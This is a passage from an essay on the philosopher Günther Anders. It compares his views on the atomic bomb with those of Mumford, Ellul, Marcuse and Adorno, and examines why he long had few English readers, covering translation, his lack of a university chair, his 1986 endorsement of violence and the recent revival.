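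Anders did not always ignore these differences. Pollmann finds ambivalence in his writing about the Holocaust, most clearly when she compares his appeals to the anti-nuclear movement with his diaries, which end with a journey to Auschwitz and to Breslau, his birthplace. His own theory also separates the two events, since the camps had a purpose and he says that the bomb has none. The comparison helps explain how ordinary people could take part in mass killing without grasping it, but not why anyone ordered the killing.

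### The bomb in the other critics

Marcuse opens *One-Dimensional Man* by asking whether the threat of an atomic catastrophe also protects the forces that perpetuate the danger. He thinks efforts to avoid the catastrophe distract people from looking for its causes in industrial society. This is a useful correction to Anders, because even a bomb that would be useless in war can help a government get citizens to accept military spending and distrust dissent.

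Adorno wrote in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) that no universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but that one does lead from the slingshot to the megaton bomb. He saw the bomb as the end of a long growth in the power to dominate, whereas Anders dated a new era from 1945. Adorno seldom wrote about the bomb at length. When Anders reproached him in 1963 for his silence, he answered that the reason was hard to put into words, but that it was perhaps the disproportion between an intellectual's clenched fist and "that device". This is close to what Anders called the Promethean gap, which Anders took as a reason to speak.

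Ellul treats the bomb as one technical product among many. In *The Technological Society* he argues that nuclear research had to produce a bomb before a power station, since a bomb is the simplest use of atomic energy and a power station poses all the same problems and more. But physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, well before anyone had a bomb, and the bomb came before commercial electricity partly because a government at war paid for it. Still, Ellul's approach has an advantage over Anders's because it directs attention to everything else the same laboratories and ministries produce.

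In the early 1960s Gehlen argued that modern culture had "crystallised": its basic possibilities were all known, and people would go on administering and refining them without creating anything fundamentally new. He called this stable final condition *posthistoire*. Mosshammer reports that the historian Lutz Niethammer also counts Anders among the thinkers of *posthistoire*. Gehlen and Anders both believed that no new epoch would follow their own, but Gehlen expected the final one to continue by itself, while Anders thought it would last only as long as people prevented nuclear war.

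In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958), the philosopher Karl Jaspers weighed the danger that the bomb could destroy all human life against the danger that totalitarian rule could destroy everything that made life worth living. He did not rule out risking the first to avoid the second. On Anders's premises this is a mistake, because humanity could outlive a dictatorship but not a nuclear war.

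### Mumford's earlier alarm

Mumford also warned of nuclear apocalypse, so the theme does not clearly set Anders apart from the other critics of technology. In March 1946, while the United States was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, Mumford published "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!" in the *Saturday Review of Literature*. He wrote that madmen were governing America, among them generals, scientists and senators, and that they were calmly carrying out acts that would end in the destruction of mankind. He argued that the public kept quiet because ordinary citizens were mad as well and took their leaders' madness for common sense. He wanted the government to stop making bombs and dismantle the ones it had.

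This was ten years before Anders's book, and it already contains the threat to all humanity and the public's failure to react. Mumford returned to the subject in *Diagnosis of Our Times* (1951), where he wrote that man had become "his own most dangerous enemy" and that his higher functions had become automatic. His next book on the theme, *In the Name of Sanity*, argued against a national security that rests on destructive power. Kirkus Reviews praised the argument but expected many readers to call it impractical.

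Anders's idea of a last age remains distinctive, since Mumford thought that people could recover from their madness and return to a sane way of life. So does his explanation of why people are incompetent in the face of the bomb. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age" (1957), an essay that Aphelis excerpts, Anders says that this incompetence is nobody's fault because it comes from the Promethean gap, so on his view the generals are perfectly sane.

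Mumford is a difficult case for this theory. Within months of Hiroshima he had understood the danger and drawn a practical conclusion, apparently without any special training of the imagination. Anders could answer that Mumford knew what the bomb meant but could not feel it in proportion. That is probably true, but it implies that people can oppose the bomb without such feeling.

The campaign against nuclear testing supports Anders better. It alarmed parents more about radioactive strontium in their children's milk than about the end of the world, and it helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests.

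## Why Anders had fewer readers

Mumford published his warning about the bomb in an American weekly. Anders published his longest essay on the subject in German, and for decades he had few readers in English. He had more readers in continental Europe. *Utopia Inverted* (2019), a special issue of the journal *Thesis Eleven*, reports that more than 50 book-length studies of Anders had appeared, and that a large literature on him had grown up in German, French and Italian over the previous 25 years.

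Most of that literature appeared after his death, because German universities had been slow to study his work. Dries (2018), in *Günther Anders aktuell*, repeats the philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann's 1992 complaint that specialists in phenomenology, Heidegger, Marxism and the philosophy of technology had all overlooked Anders. But the general public in West Germany and Austria had known him since the 1950s as an opponent of nuclear weapons, and he won an Austrian state prize in 1979 and Frankfurt's Adorno Prize in 1983. His neglect by German academics may have had different causes from his lack of readers in America.

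### Translation

English-speaking readers waited 69 years for a complete translation of the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, but only ten for Ellul's *The Technological Society*. Mumford wrote in English, as did Marcuse in *One-Dimensional Man*. The editors of a Political Theology Network symposium point out that only a small fraction of Anders's work is available in English even now.

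Still, he was never wholly untranslated. He wrote some pieces in English himself, and others appeared in translation:

- "On the Pseudo-Concreteness of Heidegger's Philosophy" (1948), in an American philosophy journal
- "The World as Phantom and as Matrix" and "Reflections on the H Bomb" (both 1956), in the New York magazine *Dissent*
- *Franz Kafka* (1960), a short book
- *Burning Conscience* (1961), his letters to and from Claude Eatherly, with "Commandments in the Atomic Age"
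- "Theses for the Atomic Age" (1962), in *The Massachusetts Review*
- an essay on Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot* (1965), in a collection of Beckett criticism

The 1956 volume has four main essays, on shame, on radio and television, on Beckett's play and on the bomb. By 1965, English readers could find at least part of each one except the essay on Promethean shame, which Müller translated in 2016. But they would have had to look in a political magazine and a literary anthology, and work out for themselves that the pieces belonged to one argument.

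Ellul had others to translate and promote his book. It was almost ignored in France in 1954, and Wilkinson, its translator, could find only one review, in the London *Times*. According to The New Atlantis, Wilkinson heard of the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara arranged the translation and promoted it, and the sociologist Robert Merton wrote an introduction.

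Anders had at least one possible sponsor in Marcuse, who asked him in July 1966 for an English version of a text on Vietnam to publish in the United States. But Dawsey reports that Anders was reluctant to approve English translations of his work. This reluctance is the best-documented cause of his neglect that was within his control.

Dawsey also blames Anders's hostile remarks about American life, but this is less convincing because Marcuse attacked American society too, and young Americans read him for it. The philosopher Carl Mitcham, whom The New Atlantis cites, thinks Ellul won readers among American activists because, during the Vietnam War, he helped them challenge their country's belief in its special mission.

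An essay for Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center (2019) suggests that Anders also had fewer readers because he was difficult to deal with and because he made Americans uncomfortable by talking incessantly about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The essay offers no evidence that either reduced his readership. Adorno was notoriously difficult as well, and Mumford remained a well-known author even though he also denounced the bomb.

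A late translation does not always keep a writer obscure. Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* did not appear in English until 1972, 25 years after its German publication, but it quickly became a standard work. By then they were famous as the heads of the Frankfurt School.

### No chair and no school

In the spring of 1930 Anders moved to Frankfurt with Hannah Arendt, then his wife, to write a habilitation thesis, the qualification for a German professorship. His subject was the philosophy of music and his supervisor was the theologian Paul Tillich. He never formally submitted the thesis. Ellensohn and Putz, the editors of his letters, think the reasons may have been Tillich's objections and his hesitation as university politics grew more extreme.

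Anders put much of the blame on Adorno, who had qualified under Tillich in February 1931. When they argued about it by letter in 1963, Adorno recalled that Anders's thesis had struck him as extremely Heideggerian and that its musical basis was too narrow. Anders agreed completely about the music, but said Adorno had mistaken the worn-out scraps of Anders's Freiburg training for his newest suit. The letters show that Adorno disliked the thesis, but not that he stopped it.

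The failure made little difference at first, since the Nazis drove Jewish lecturers, including Adorno, out of the universities in 1933. It mattered more after the war, when emigrants who had once taught at a German university had a stronger claim to return to one.

Anders's relations with the Institute for Social Research, the Frankfurt School's base, were no better. Horkheimer helped him get his American visa in 1936 by inviting him to work there. Once he arrived, nothing came of his proposals for articles on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the novelist Alfred Döblin, and the Institute's journal printed only book reviews by him. In 1941 Horkheimer suggested to Adorno that "the starving Günther Stern" might write a supplementary piece for a small fee. That autumn Friedrich Pollock, who managed the Institute, reported that Marcuse was terrified of ending up as "a second Günther Stern".

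Anders later kept his own distance from the Institute. In 1953, although he badly needed the money, he refused a commission to prepare a German version of *The Authoritarian Personality*, a study of prejudice that Adorno had co-written, because he objected to its methods. He later said he had remained an outsider whom the Institute could hardly classify. When English-speaking readers discovered the Frankfurt School in the 1970s, they had no particular reason to look for him.

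Anders hoped for a professorship until the mid-1950s. The philosopher Ernst Bloch recommended him to universities in East Germany, and Plessner recommended him to the Free University in West Berlin, but none hired him. In 1957, after the first volume had made him well known, the Free University approached him again. Anders later told Adorno that it had offered him a chair, but his editors say that it invited him to apply for one. He declined, writing to the dean that "one cannot be paid for contradiction".

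Anders told Adorno that lecturing to students every day would have spoiled the direct language he needed, because the bomb did not hang only over university roofs. Adorno had argued that a professor could influence gifted young people he could hardly reach from outside. Anders may have been right about his own prose, but he lost the lasting influence Adorno had in mind. Professors train the people who later edit their work, teach it and write books about it, and Anders had no such students.

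Standard histories also left him out. Richard Wolin's *Heidegger's Children* (2001) covers Arendt, Marcuse, Karl Löwith and Hans Jonas, but not Anders. Joachim Fischer, a historian of philosophical anthropology, ranks him as a "side author" beside Gehlen and Plessner. Anders has this minor place because most of his early writing on anthropology went unpublished. His lecture on unworldliness came out in French in the 1930s, but a German edition of the early writing appeared only in 2018.

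### Writing for the occasion

Anders thought it absurd for philosophers to write only for one another, "as if a baker baked his rolls only for bakers". He wrote diaries, fables, open letters and poems as well as essays. He told Adorno that one sometimes had to compose for the mouth organ, because people had no other instrument for the tune they needed. Dries thinks that German academics found him difficult for this reason. But Walter Benjamin also wrote essays and fragments, and scholars have studied him extensively, so the form cannot have been decisive.

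The long gap between the two volumes probably did more harm. In those 24 years Anders wrote books on Hiroshima, Eichmann, Vietnam and space travel. When Marcuse praised the 1956 volume in 1978, Anders replied that this made him a little sad. He had cobbled it together a quarter of a century earlier, and he preferred his books on Vietnam and the nuclear threat.

Anders's campaigning against the bomb won him readers, at least in German. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, the editor of *Das Argument*, a Marxist journal popular with left-wing students, wrote that nobody except Bertrand Russell had done as much as Anders to shape the journal's political outlook (quoted in Dries 2019, *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung*). The campaign may also have narrowed his reputation, since Dries finds that leading figures in the student movement knew him mainly as a critic of the bomb.

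### Marcuse's students

Marcuse became a hero of the student movement of the late 1960s, and Anders did not, though he supported it. In 1967 he published a pamphlet that set reports of atrocities in Vietnam beside a speech by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In February 1968 he sent greetings to the international Vietnam congress in West Berlin and told the students that he shared their hopes and their outrage. Yet Wolfgang Kraushaar's chronicle of the movement, which runs to about 2,000 pages, mentions Anders only eight times.

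Kraushaar says that Marcuse was lucky to be in the right place at the right time. He was teaching in California, and *One-Dimensional Man* came out in 1964, just before the protests began. Anders lived in Vienna, and his book had come out eight years earlier. Dries adds that the book did not suit the mood of the movement, because Anders treated technology, not rebellious youth, as the force changing history.

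Anders made this difference clear in *Visit Beautiful Vietnam* (1968). He wrote that technology was already transforming the world every day, so activists had to interpret those changes before they could know what a revolution should aim at. He added that socialism would not end the alienation that technology causes. Students who had just discovered Marx had little interest in these arguments. Marcuse was almost as gloomy about modern society, but he gave students a part to play in changing it.

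### The dispute over violence

Anders attracted more attention in his mid-eighties than he had in the 1960s. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, he told the magazine *natur* that nonviolent protest against nuclear technology had achieved nothing. He dismissed symbolic protests as mere show. He argued that those who kept nuclear weapons and reactors were threatening everyone, so humanity was in a state of emergency and people were entitled to use force against them in self-defence, including lethal force. He added that violence could only be a means of reaching a condition without violence.

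The interview and the replies to it appeared in 1987 in a book, *Gewalt – ja oder nein* ("Violence: Yes or No"). Horst Mahler, a lawyer who had helped found the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, called Anders a "desk murderer". He wrote that in 1970 he would have taken such an appeal for prophecy, but that it now came too late. (Mahler himself later became a neo-Nazi.)

Anders's position also conflicts with his own theory. If the people in charge of the bomb are only parts of an apparatus, then killing some of them would achieve little, because others would replace them.

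The scandal did not drive Anders's readers away. Dawsey says it led many people to study his writings, and it came too late to explain why English speakers had ignored him since 1956.

### The revival

English-language interest in Anders began to grow well before the full translation. Paul van Dijk published a study of him in English in 2000, and a volume of essays followed in 2015. Scholars also founded an International Günther Anders Society in 2012, held conferences in Vienna and Freiburg, and edited his unpublished papers. Two of them, Müller and Dries, then prepared the 2025 edition of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, helping to bring Anders to English readers much as the Santa Barbara center had done for Ellul sixty years earlier.

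Reviewers usually attribute the revival to the state of the world. In 2026, Dawsey cited fear of climate change, authoritarian politics, high-tech warfare and technologies such as artificial intelligence and robotics. In 2018, Dries argued that Anders's analyses of automation, surveillance and the customer as an unpaid worker fit digital life with little adjustment. These are good reasons to read Anders, but it is conjecture that they explain the revival.

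In 2024 an essayist in The Brooklyn Rail tried replacing the word "atom" in Anders's texts with "climate". The Promethean gap still applies fairly well, since hardly anyone can picture what a century of emissions will do. His remedy, refusal, applies less well. People can refuse to build a bomb, but as the essayist concedes, dealing with climate change also requires building new sources of energy.

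In March 2026, a reviewer in Public Discourse, a conservative American journal, applied the gap to artificial intelligence. He describes a two-day meeting on technology and human nature at which technology entrepreneurs spoke on the first day. They had all left by the second, when religious leaders and philosophers were due to speak. The reviewer concludes that such people cannot even imagine being morally accountable for what they make, but the friend who told him the story had concluded that they were not interested. That would put them outside Anders's theory, which covers only people who cannot imagine the effects of their work.

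The same reviewer says that Anders, like Mumford and Ellul, asked the right questions. The reviewer finds the answers in Christian metaphysics. Dawsey also recommends the book, but looks for them in a critique of capitalism.
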